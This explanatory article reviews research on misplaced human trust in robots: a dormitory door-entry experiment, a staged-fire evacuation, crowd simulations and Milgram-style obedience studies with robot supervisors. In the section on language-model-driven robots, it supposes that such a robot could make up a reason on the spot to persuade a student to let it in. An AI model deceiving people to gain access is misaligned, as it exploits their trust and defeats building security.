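# Misplaced trust in robots that give instructions

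## What it means to treat a robot as an authority

People sometimes follow a robot's instructions as though it knew better than they did or had a right to give orders, when neither is true. Psychologists and engineers study the problem through accidents with autopilots and other automation, and through experiments on how people respond to a robot's requests.

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes one such experiment, run at two Harvard dormitories in March 2016. A small wheeled robot stood beside a locked dormitory door and asked students in a synthetic voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" In a few of the 72 trials, it asked to get out instead. A sign at the door discouraged residents from letting others follow them inside, and less than a week before the study every student had received an email about thieves who get in that way.

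A student who opens the door may think the robot knows where it is going, or that somebody in charge must have sent it. These beliefs can be wrong in different ways.

### Kinds of authority

Patients believe a doctor because they think the doctor knows more than they do, which gives the doctor authority of knowledge. A traffic officer has authority to command, because the law gives the officer the right to stop traffic, and drivers have to stop even when they can see that the road is clear. A robot can have modest authority of knowledge if it has better sensors or a better map than the person it is instructing. Any right a robot has to give orders is usually delegated authority, which it has only because it speaks for a person or organization that holds that authority, such as a police force or a hospital.

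Trust in a robot's knowledge is misplaced when its map is out of date, its sensors have failed, or people assume that its skill at another task carries over. Trust in its authority to command is misplaced when people obey it because of a uniform or a flashing light, although no law or role gives it that authority. Being right doesn't give it that authority either, so a security robot may correctly warn that a path is icy and still have no right to close it.

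Delegated authority can fail because the robot does not represent a real organisation. In another version of the Harvard experiment, the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, a food-delivery start-up that the researchers had made up. Anyone who opened the door because of the company had misplaced their trust. Delegated authority can also fail when the organisation is real, because a hospital's robot is no longer acting for the hospital once an attacker controls it. Booth and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers took control of robots on general sale.

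### Trust, overtrust and compliance

Two definitions of trust recur in research on robots. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Wagner and Arkin (2011) wanted a definition that a robot could compute with, so they defined trust in terms of risk. A person trusts another party when they have put something at risk and believe that the other party will act to reduce that risk.

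Wagner and Arkin's running example is the trust fall, a game in which one person leans back and another catches them. The person leaning back has to act first, without knowing what the catcher will do. Unlike staying upright, leaning back makes the outcome depend on the catcher, and it is worth doing only if the catcher catches them. Someone who follows a robot down an unfamiliar corridor is in the same position as the person leaning back, while someone who leaves by the door they came in through doesn't depend on the robot.

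Booth and colleagues preferred the risk definition because the robot at the dormitory door was not helping the student with any of the student's own goals. They used it to define overtrust as an unfounded belief that the robot will not deceive and carries no risk. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. The first error concerns the robot's intentions (in practice, those of whoever runs it), and the second concerns its competence. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues complain in *Overtrusting robots* that the field has no shared framework for the subject. A definition that covers both errors is trusting a robot more than its reliability or its intentions warrant in the situation.

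Compliance, unlike trust, means doing what the robot asks or orders, whatever the reason. People comply out of politeness, curiosity or hurry as well as trust. At Harvard, 15 individuals and groups identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them still helped it through the door. Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, but people who had a bomb in mind seem unlikely to have believed that the robot carried no risk. People can also trust a machine without using it. Lee and See describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

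Overreliance is also a behaviour. It means following a robot when one's own judgement or another source would have served better. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, which can occur even when the machine gives no instructions. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The aim is therefore calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the robot's reliability in the present situation, rather than simply less trust.

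### When following is the better policy

Whether a person should follow a robot depends on the person as well as the robot. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of work on AI-assisted decisions, likewise says that deciding whether it is appropriate to rely on software's advice requires considering the relative accuracy of human and machine. Let r be the probability that the robot is right, and h the probability that the person, deciding alone, is right. Always following the robot gives an error rate of 1 − r, and never following it gives 1 − h. If all errors are equally serious, always following is the better policy when r > h.

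When the robot and the person agree, deferring to the robot makes no difference, because the person does the same thing either way. So r − h equals the share of occasions on which only the robot is right, minus the share on which only the person is right.

Both numbers depend on the situation, which an average can hide. For example, an imaginary robot directs people through a large building, where each choice is between two routes. The corridor it favours is usually clear but occasionally blocked.

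| Situation | Instructions | Robot right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor clear | 950 | 931 (98%) | 855 (90%) |
| Corridor blocked | 50 | 10 (20%) | 35 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 941 (94.1%) | 890 (89%) |

Someone who knows only the bottom row should follow the robot every time. But when the corridor is blocked, the robot's map still shows it as open, and the robot sends people the wrong way four times in five (r = 0.2). Most people can see the obstruction and go round it (h = 0.7). A person who followed the robot when the corridor was clear and their own eyes when it was blocked would be right 966 times in 1,000, more often than someone who always followed the robot or always followed their own eyes.

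This person's trust has what Lee and See call high temporal specificity, meaning that it tracks changes in what the machine can do from one moment to the next. Trust with low temporal specificity reflects only the machine's long-run performance. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes an experiment with a robot whose reliability changed late. The 110 participants imagined a four-week safari holiday, with a robot at home feeding their cat. Each day they chose between a day trip with no way to call home and a dull drive to a village, where they could check on the feeding and raise an alarm if it had failed. The robot worked without fault until the fourth week and then failed on three consecutive days, which killed the cat if the participant had gone on the day trips. During the weeks without failures, trust rose quickly and participants checked less often.

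Checking less after three good weeks can be reasonable. A person who began with no idea how reliable the robot was could use Laplace's rule of succession to put the chance of a failure on day 22 at 1 in 23. Whether that is low enough depends on how much worse a cat's death would be than a missed day trip, so the test has to take account of how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose that the person and the robot disagree about two options, and that the robot is the one in the right with probability p. Let a be the cost of following a wrong instruction and b the cost of ignoring a right one. Following then costs (1 − p)a on average and ignoring costs pb, so following is better when

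p > a / (a + b).

If wrongly following the robot and wrongly ignoring it are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the r > h rule. In the clear corridor, if robot and person err independently, the robot is right in about 84% of their disagreements, so the person should follow it. But if following wrongly is nine times as bad as ignoring wrongly, the threshold rises to 90% and the person should ignore the robot. In the blocked corridor, the robot is right in only about 10% of disagreements. If ignoring a right instruction is twenty times as bad as following a wrong one, though, the threshold drops below 5% and the person should still follow. For the same reason, it makes sense to leave a building when a fire alarm sounds, even if the alarm is usually false. At the dormitory door, wrongly following is plausibly the worse mistake, since it could let in a thief, while a genuine delivery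 can wait a few minutes.

All of this concerns authority based on knowledge, which differs from authority to command. A driver has to stop for a traffic officer even when the driver has the better view of the road (h > r). When a robot claims authority to command, or to speak for someone who has it, it also matters who gave it that right, and its accuracy doesn't establish that right.

### Why a compliance rate is not enough

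An overall compliance rate doesn't show whether people follow a robot only when it is right. If a robot is right 90% of the time, people who follow all of its right instructions and none of its wrong ones comply 90% of the time. People who follow 90% of the right instructions and 90% of the wrong ones have the same compliance rate. Telling the two groups apart requires measuring separately how often people follow the robot when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

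Researchers who study advice from software have defined reliance more carefully than those who study robots. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" only for rejecting right advice.

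Even the two rates leave something out, since a person who follows a wrong instruction may have been about to make the same mistake alone. Most of the 22 experiments therefore had people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter in this design. If the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the person either keeps the answer (correct self-reliance) or drops it (over-reliance). If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the person either takes the advice or wrongly sticks with the answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests advice from language models, turns such counts into rates and divides one by the other:

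(rate of following right advice) / (rate of following wrong advice).

A ratio of 1 means that people follow just as readily either way. The second imaginary group above scores exactly 1.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and separates it from the person's ability to tell situations apart. A person can therefore score badly either by following recommendations too often overall or by following them about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. A general warning might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

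The answer-first design is hard to use with robots because people in a smoke-filled corridor cannot write down which exit they would take before considering the robot's suggestion. An experiment in which the robot is always wrong measures only how often people follow bad guidance. One famous example is a simulated fire at Georgia Tech, in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot. Such a result can still be evidence of overreliance if the participants demonstrably had better information of their own, but it cannot show whether they would have followed a reliable robot more readily.

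### Whom the participants obey

Many robots in these studies are less capable than they look. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a hidden person operates a robot that participants may believe is autonomous. In the Harvard study, the operator sat out of sight, watched through the robot's camera and chose its replies from a short script. If a student asked a question, the robot could answer "Yes", "No" or "My name is Gaia", or repeat itself.

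The method lets researchers study how people treat a robot before anyone can build it, and gives every participant much the same robot. But the experimenter decides when the robot errs, so the results show how readily people follow a robot that makes those errors, not how often real robots go wrong. Participants may also guess that a human is in control and respond to that human. Booth and colleagues asked their participants afterwards whether they had thought the robot was autonomous, and the answers did not predict who had helped it.

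A more general objection is that participants obey the experimenter and not the robot. Volunteers in a laboratory assume that a university would not let anyone come to harm, and they see that the robot is part of the procedure. They may therefore follow its instructions because they think the researcher wants them to, much as people in Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. If so, the compliance rate measures participants' trust in the university rather than their trust in the robot.

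Researchers can weaken the objection that people are only obeying the researcher by keeping themselves out of view. The Harvard students became participants by walking up to the door, and had no contact with the experimenters before they met the robot. Researchers can also compare robots that behave or look different, which should make little difference if people are only obeying the researcher. Neither remedy is complete, since a student may assume that any robot on university grounds has the university's permission. But real robots also have an organisation behind them, and people's faith in a hospital will affect how they treat its robot. A laboratory result that rests on trust in the institution may therefore still hold outside the laboratory, though it would be a mistake to report it as a finding about faith in machines rather than delegated authority.

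Short scripts are becoming unnecessary, because general-purpose language models can now control robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the AI company Anthropic, found that such models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller. By October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could specify a gripper's exact positions directly, though it paused for seconds between movements, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in November the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. These models can also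 hold conversations. The Harvard robot could give only a stock phrase to a student who asked why it wanted to come in, but a robot running one of these models could make up a reason on the spot for that student.

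## Following a robot out of a burning building

The best-known evidence that people follow robots too readily comes from a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). Paul Robinette, then a doctoral student there, and four colleagues reported it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They imagined stationing robots in high-rise buildings to point people to the exits when an alarm went off. Beforehand, they worried that people would ignore such a robot, and Robinette expected to have to prove it trustworthy, according to Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

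### The staged fire

The volunteers, most of them students, thought they had come to follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. The brightly coloured robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. For some volunteers it drove straight to the conference room. For others it went into the wrong room first and travelled in a circle twice before finding the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The main experiment had 13 people in each group, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by team member Alan Wagner.

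While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway the volunteer had come through with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and used white arms as pointers. The robot's sign glowed red, and the alarm came with the words "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!", according to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016).

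The robot pointed each volunteer to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 went where the robot directed them, including the 13 who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier.

Engadget reports that 30 people started the experiment, but two never left the conference room and the researchers removed another two from the study. All 26 who came out and made a choice followed the robot, but that is too few people to rule out a minority who would ignore it. If one person in ten would ignore such a robot, all 26 people in a group would still follow it about 6% of the time.

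### Broken robots and a dark room

The team then tried three variations on 16 more people. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer it had broken down. In another, the robot stayed where it was. In the last, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance during the fire.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people overall followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Larson adds in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots* that two of the six people in the dark-room version went into the room and two stayed with the robot. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

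| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided well on the way in | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided badly on the way in | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down (5 people) or stayed put (5 people) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

Nine out of ten is arguably a stranger result than 26 out of 26, since half of those ten had just heard an experimenter say that the robot was broken. But groups of ten and six are very small. The dark room was the only version in which most people didn't do as the robot directed. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute account, too, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. The two who waited beside it deserve as much attention as the two who went in, because they had stopped looking for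 a way out, which could be the more dangerous mistake in a real fire.

Larson reports that students, when asked afterwards why they had trusted the robot, mentioned its "emergency guide" sign and described the robot as an authority figure. The sign could have suggested that someone had programmed the exits into the robot, giving it authority based on knowledge, or that the building's managers had put it there to direct people, giving it delegated authority. The students' answers don't distinguish between the two. Either way, the sign gave this robot authority, as the invented company's logo had for the one at Harvard. Robinette wanted to repeat the experiment without the sign.

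According to Wagner's slides, few participants noticed the exit sign because they were looking at the robot. Participants also rated the emergency low for realism, although they did report more confusion.

### Simulated fires, where people gave up on the robot

Georgia Tech engineers had tested evacuation robots in computer simulations for years before the staged fire. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (2012), Robinette and Howard compared two robot designs by putting 15 volunteers through seven scenarios each, including one without a robot. A much larger pair of simulations led the team to expect that people would abandon a robot that had made a mistake.

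For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people online to find the exit of a virtual office building in two rounds. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. A bad one either wandered for 90 seconds before finding it or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. In the emergency version, 129 participants had 60 seconds to get out and "survive", and they were told that about half of people got out without a robot.

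Of those who chose the robot in the first round, 29 out of 30 chose it again if it had guided them well, compared with 31 out of 60 if it had guided them badly. Whether the robot had wandered or gone to the wrong place made little difference.

The other version offered its 106 participants a one-dollar bonus for a quick exit instead of survival, and they were much more willing to choose the robot again after it failed. Of the 60 people it had failed, 42 chose it again, compared with 25 of the 30 it had guided well. Twenty of those 42 did not report trusting the robot, and 12 of the 20 said they chose it out of curiosity. This is a good example of compliance without trust. Robinette and colleagues concluded that small sums of money are a poor substitute for danger in this kind of research.

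People in the simulated emergency stopped using a robot that had failed, but people in the smoky hallway kept following one. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger makes people more willing to hand over responsibility for what happens to them. They may be right, but two findings count against this explanation. Raising the stakes in the simulations made people warier of the robot at the start. In the first round, 70% chose to use it in the emergency version, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many of those who declined did not want to trust a machine with their lives. The students in the staged fire also did not find the fire very realistic.

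A simpler explanation is that the failures differed. In the simulation, the robot had already failed at the job it was about to do again, and participants had "died" as a result. In the building, it had been slow to find a conference room. A reader commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) objected that leading people to a meeting is not what an emergency robot is for, so doing it badly is weak evidence of how the robot will do in an emergency. The choice was also presented differently. Online participants were asked whether they wanted a robot, while those in the building found one already in the hallway with its lights on and had to think of any alternative themselves.

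People in simulations could also be far too patient with robots. In a pilot study, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched the whole building except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes, and the team dropped that version because it took too long.

### Robots against crowds

Nobody in the staged fire had other people to follow. Real evacuees usually do, so Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested whether people would follow a robot when a crowd went the other way. In their 2019 online simulation, 480 people followed a robot to a meeting room, either directly or after a pointless figure of eight around an office. Then an alarm gave them 40 seconds to get out. The robot directed them to the right, while for half of them a crowd of simulated people ran to the left. Both exits were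 out of sight and equally far away.

The robots guided people in two ways. In "shepherding", one robot leads a person all the way to the exit. In a "handoff", robots stand at the junctions and each points the person to the next robot. The table shows the share of people who followed the robot's guidance.

| Guidance | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
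| Shepherding after a mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Handoff, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Handoff after a mistake | 19% | 3% |

Across the four conditions with a crowd, about 15% of people followed the robot. In the two handoff conditions, 87% and 90% followed the crowd.

An earlier mistake by a shepherding robot lowered the rate at which people followed it by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by 33 when there was one. The mistake seems to have put people off mainly when they had somebody else to follow. This may help explain why volunteers in the staged fire followed a robot they had just seen go wrong, since they had no other guide.

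Both exits were equally good, so neither choice was an error, and the crowd results don't show people sensibly resisting a machine. A crowd can also be wrong, since each person may only be following the others, but its movement can be informative because the people at the front may have seen the fire.

An experiment with a physical robot gives another low figure. Boukas and colleagues (2015) modelled crowd movement by dividing the floor into cells and applying simple rules for moving between them, then had a robot guide people in a simulated evacuation. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that the robot persuaded about 12% of the evacuees to follow it and that evacuation times improved.

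Twelve percent may be enough for crowd control, though it is far below 26 out of 26. Such a robot is meant to draw some people away from a congested exit, and if everyone obeyed it, the crush could move to another door. Wagner cites earlier modelling in which guidance that reached only a small percentage of evacuees greatly improved survival.

### A second unannounced alarm

The study closest to a replication of the staged fire came from Wagner's own group, by then at Pennsylvania State University. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm that 112 participants were not expecting, and found that 95.28% followed the robot's guidance. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but no whole number out of 112, so it probably leaves out six participants and means that five did not follow.

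The procedure was similar to that of the first experiment, but without smoke. An experimenter introduced each participant to a robot and said it would guide them to their task. The robot, which a person drove remotely, led them to a room and gestured with its arms towards a cubicle, where they sat down to read an article. Four minutes later the alarm went off. The robot turned to the door, pointed, and set off towards an exit that was further away and that the participant had never used. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that both exits had ordinary exit signs. It analyses the 14 people who met a single shepherding robot on their own, two of whom did not follow it.

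Other participants met three robots, placed by the task room, at a junction and near the exit, which handed them on from one to the next. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested both layouts with groups as well as individuals. The handoff had deterred most people online, but it can't have deterred many in the real corridor, because only about five people refused in total. People got out faster with several robots than with one. They didn't start any sooner, so they saved the time on the way to the exit.

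This is a serious reason to doubt the online simulations. If a robot design can persuade a quarter of people on a screen and nearly everyone in a corridor, the low figures for robots competing with crowds may not carry over to real buildings either. A physical test with a real crowd going the other way would be more conclusive than another simulation. Nayyar and Wagner planned a similar test, in which actors would ignore the robot's directions.

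The second experiment confirms that people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. It is much weaker evidence of overtrust, because the robot led them to a real, signed exit and, in the main procedure, had not made a mistake beforehand.

### Does "overtrust" fit?

The people in the conference room made a more sensible choice in going to the back exit than the phrase "ignored the exit sign" suggests. The way they had come led through a hallway full of smoke. An exit sign shows where a door is, but not whether there is a fire in front of it. A robot connected to the building's sensors could have information about the fire that they had no way to get.

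Habit is also a poor guide in a fire. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in by, and crowding at exits kills people. Wagner gives the example of the Station nightclub fire of 2003, in which 100 people died. An evacuation guide is therefore useful mainly when it directs people to a different exit from the one they would have chosen.

This robot had no such knowledge. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) points out that people may assume a robot has knowledge, and here that assumption was false. It was still reasonable for the 13 people who had seen only good guidance. The robot had the right label and a clean record, and as far as they could tell, it could plausibly know more than they did. Calling their choice overtrust judges it by facts that the experimenters had hidden from them.

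What about the 13 who had seen the robot go wrong? Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that a person starts out 90% sure that the robot is a competent guide. A competent guide would blunder like that on one trip in 20, and an incompetent one on half of its trips. By Bayes' rule, seeing the blunder should cut the person's confidence to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47%.

That is a big drop in the chance that the guide is competent, but even an incompetent guide may point to a usable exit. If it does so half the time, and a competent one 95% of the time, the chance that this exit is usable falls only from about 90% to about 71%. Someone facing a smoky hallway might reasonably follow the robot at either figure. The experiment recorded only whether each person followed, so it would not have detected a loss of confidence too small to change that decision. All thirteen people who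 followed could therefore have noticed the robot's mistakes and taken them into account.

"Overtrust" best describes what happened with the dark room, where people could see that the entrance was blocked and knew they could try the way they had come in. Two went in anyway, and two stood and waited. The word also fits the people who followed a robot after hearing that it had broken down, unless they took its flashing lights to mean that someone had repaired it. The strongest evidence of overtrust therefore comes from the smallest groups, not from the group behind the famous number, whose behaviour is easiest to defend.

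The low realism scores also make it hard to dismiss the objection that participants were obeying the experimenter. A student who had guessed that the fire was fake risked nothing by following the robot, so was not trusting it in Wagner's sense. The second experiment has the same weakness, because an experimenter also handed each participant over to the robot.

The staged fire also didn't include a comparison with another kind of guide. Nayyar and colleagues note that most people comply closely with directions in an emergency, whoever gives them. If the students would have followed a stranger in a high-visibility vest or a cardboard arrow to the back exit just as readily, the finding is more about emergencies than about robots. It would still matter to anyone who installs a robot, because people would also obey one with an outdated map.

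### Should an evacuation robot give orders?

Despite these results, Wagner wants evacuation robots to sound more commanding, because the usual problem in a real emergency is getting people to move at all. After the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Many people who hear an alarm assume it is false and do nothing. Unlike a siren, a robot could go up to the stragglers and address them individually.

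One of the five design principles in Wagner's review is "Be authoritative." He suggests police-style beacon lights, forceful gestures and spoken commands, and advises against childish or overly commercial designs. The robot should keep its exchanges short and not stop for questions, since people may slow down to marvel at it. This advice is in tension with having the robot explain its directions, which his group has also tested.

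Wagner argues that it is ethical for a robot to demand that people leave, assuming it is trying to save their lives, but not to threaten them. He also thinks that lying or exaggerating to make people comply is generally wrong, though a robot might be justified in withholding some news, as a firefighter may keep quiet about a relative's death until everyone is outside.

One objection to a commanding manner is that it makes people more likely to follow wrong instructions as well as right ones. Wagner's review gives the example of the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, when announcements over the public address system told people to return to their desks. He also warns that evacuees may follow a lost robot or wait for one to arrive before leaving, and that firefighters may hurry less if they believe robots are handling the evacuation.

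His answer is another of the five principles, "do no harm". Developers should have to show that a robot will not send people towards danger or get in their way, and a building is better off with no robots than with untested ones. He expects the robots to need testing every year, like other emergency equipment, because an outdated map could lead people to a door that no longer exists. A wrong order would do the most damage when the fire itself has just blocked a corridor, and yearly testing would not catch that.

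Treating "leave now" and "go this way" as separate instructions resolves part of the disagreement. The case for shouting "leave now" is strong, because leaving makes sense even when most alarms are false. Whether to shout "go this way" depends on the robot's information about the route. People in both physical experiments followed a robot's directions very readily, so giving directions more forcefully would add little and could discourage people from turning back when they see a blocked door. However, neither experiment compared a commanding robot with a mild one, so the benefit of a forceful "leave now" is still a guess.

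Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) argue in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* that legal liability and problems of trust, including the danger that people will follow a faulty robot, largely rule out robots as authoritative guides. They study instead how robots already in a building should behave when people are trying to get out. In their simulated hotel fire, 56 participants walked down a narrow corridor with four robots in it. Participants liked it best when the robots pulled over to the side, and least when the robots drove down the middle towards the exit. Wagner's plan uses similar robots, such as hallway cleaners, but turns them into guides when the alarm sounds. Manufacturers of cleaning robots may therefore have to choose whether their machines should direct people down a corridor or get out of their way.

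## Obeying a robot that supervises work

People in a smoky corridor follow a robot because they want to get out and hope it knows the way. At work, people often want to stop when a supervisor tells them to carry on, and whether they obey depends on the supervisor's authority much more than on whether the supervisor knows more than they do. Most researchers who have tested how much authority a robot can have borrowed their method from Stanley Milgram's experiments.

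### From electric shocks to file names

Milgram told his volunteers that the study was about learning and memory. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, the volunteer acted as "teacher", an accomplice of Milgram's sat behind a wall and played the "learner", and an experimenter in a grey lab coat ran the session. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next switch on a machine that seemed to give increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, though the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used four scripted prods, starting with a request to continue and ending with a statement that the teacher had no choice. In the best-known versions, nearly two thirds of the volunteers went to 450 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) point out in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that Milgram ran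 24 versions and only some produced such a clear majority.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues at the University of Manitoba used a tedious task instead of electric shocks. They asked people to change the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce examples for a machine-learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and participants did not know in advance how many there would be. The researchers told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time, according to two of the team in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

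Participants who tried to leave heard "Please continue. We need more data." If they kept insisting, they heard three firmer prods, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." They could leave if they still refused. If they gave in but objected again later, the prods restarted from the mildest. Participants who never refused through all four prods worked until the 80-minute limit.

Half the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter. The others had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall with a child's voice, which sat on a desk. A hidden operator controlled it from the next room. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the researchers told participants that the Nao was highly advanced in artificial intelligence and needed "thinking time", which gave the operator time to choose a reply.

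With the man supervising, 86% of participants worked for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the Nao. Those percentages fit 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13. IEEE Spectrum concluded that people would probably obey a robot "nearly as predictably" as a human, and *Aye, robot* (2014), in the university's UM Today, left out the "nearly". Both overstate the result, because the share of people who kept working for the robot was only about half the share who did so for the man.

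Still, 46% is a lot for a small plastic robot that could not keep anyone in the room. Participants argued with it, offered compromises and reminded it that they were free to go, and many then went back to renaming files. Some told the researchers afterwards that they had thought it might be broken. People in the staged fire also followed a robot that they had heard was broken. Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that 76% called the robot a legitimate authority but found it hard to explain why.

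The researchers had put the Nao in charge of the session, so it had the authority to hand out files but not to keep people there, and the participants had been told this before they started. Those who stayed because they believed the robot could insist had misplaced their trust. But the 80-minute count also includes people who stayed out of politeness or to avoid a scene, and they had made no mistake about the robot's authority.

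Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, tested machines with other bodies. A disc-shaped robot kept 38% of people working to the end, and a computer server with lights and sounds kept 50%. The figures for the man and the Nao are the same as in 2013, so they almost certainly come from the same participants and not a replication. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether participants thought it was autonomous, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority might matter more. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. Still, the server kept about as large a share of people working as the humanoid did, which gives at least some reason to doubt that people obey robots because they look human.

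### A coach who asks for more practice

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) chose a task that was hard as well as dull. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles and practised until they felt ready for a test. After each image, a coach called Alex told them how many they had got right. After every 25 images, the screen showed an invented score slightly above the pass mark. The first four times a participant pressed the button to move on to the test, Alex urged them to keep practising, in words adapted from Milgram's prods. The fifth press ended the session, and there was no test.

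Unlike the Nao in Manitoba, these robots ran on their own program. The human coach followed the same script and ignored any question it did not cover. Compliance here means the time people kept practising between the first press and the fifth.

| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 military cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Small disc-shaped robot | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
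| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

The differences between the robots were not statistically significant. People practised for about nine minutes before the first press whoever the coach was, so the robots didn't discourage them from the task itself. They also found the vehicles just as accurately under a robot coach as under a human one.

The cadets, from the US Air Force Academy, live under a strict chain of command, and the researchers had wondered whether this would make them more obedient to robots. It apparently did not, as civilians stayed an average of 9.7 minutes for the robots and cadets stayed 9.3. The cadets did stay longer than the civilians for the human coach, a fourth-year cadet who was senior to most of them. Perhaps the academy had taught them to obey rank, which the robots lacked. This explanation is tentative because a different woman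 coached each group and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups statistically. Part of the cadet data had also appeared in a 2019 paper, so the two publications are not separate confirmations.

It is less clear that the robots caused the extra ten minutes, because nobody practised without a coach, and an on-screen message saying "please continue" might have worked as well. Continuing could also be reasonable, since a coach who recommends more practice before a test may well be right. The advice was harder to defend in the last two prods, when the coach acknowledged that the person's performance was already adequate. Several participants complained afterwards that the coaches' feedback had not helped them learn. Haring and colleagues think this may have weakened the robots' delegated authority, while ordinary social pressure kept participants obeying the human coaches.

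### Ninety percent for the robot and the professor

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) of SWPS University in Poland had either a professor or a robot order volunteers to shock a learner in the next room. For ethical reasons, the shocks went no higher than the tenth switch, at 150 volts, a third of the way up Milgram's scale. Science in Poland reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

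Two years later, the same group used the file-name task again. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025), Maj, Grzyb and colleagues had either a human or Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, supervise the work. The supervisor prodded participants who showed reluctance, for example those who paused for more than ten seconds. The study found that 63% of people obeyed the robot, compared with 75% for the human. Maj and colleagues call the robot's figure "notably lower" in the abstract, while Maj, quoted by SWPS University, calls it "slightly lower".

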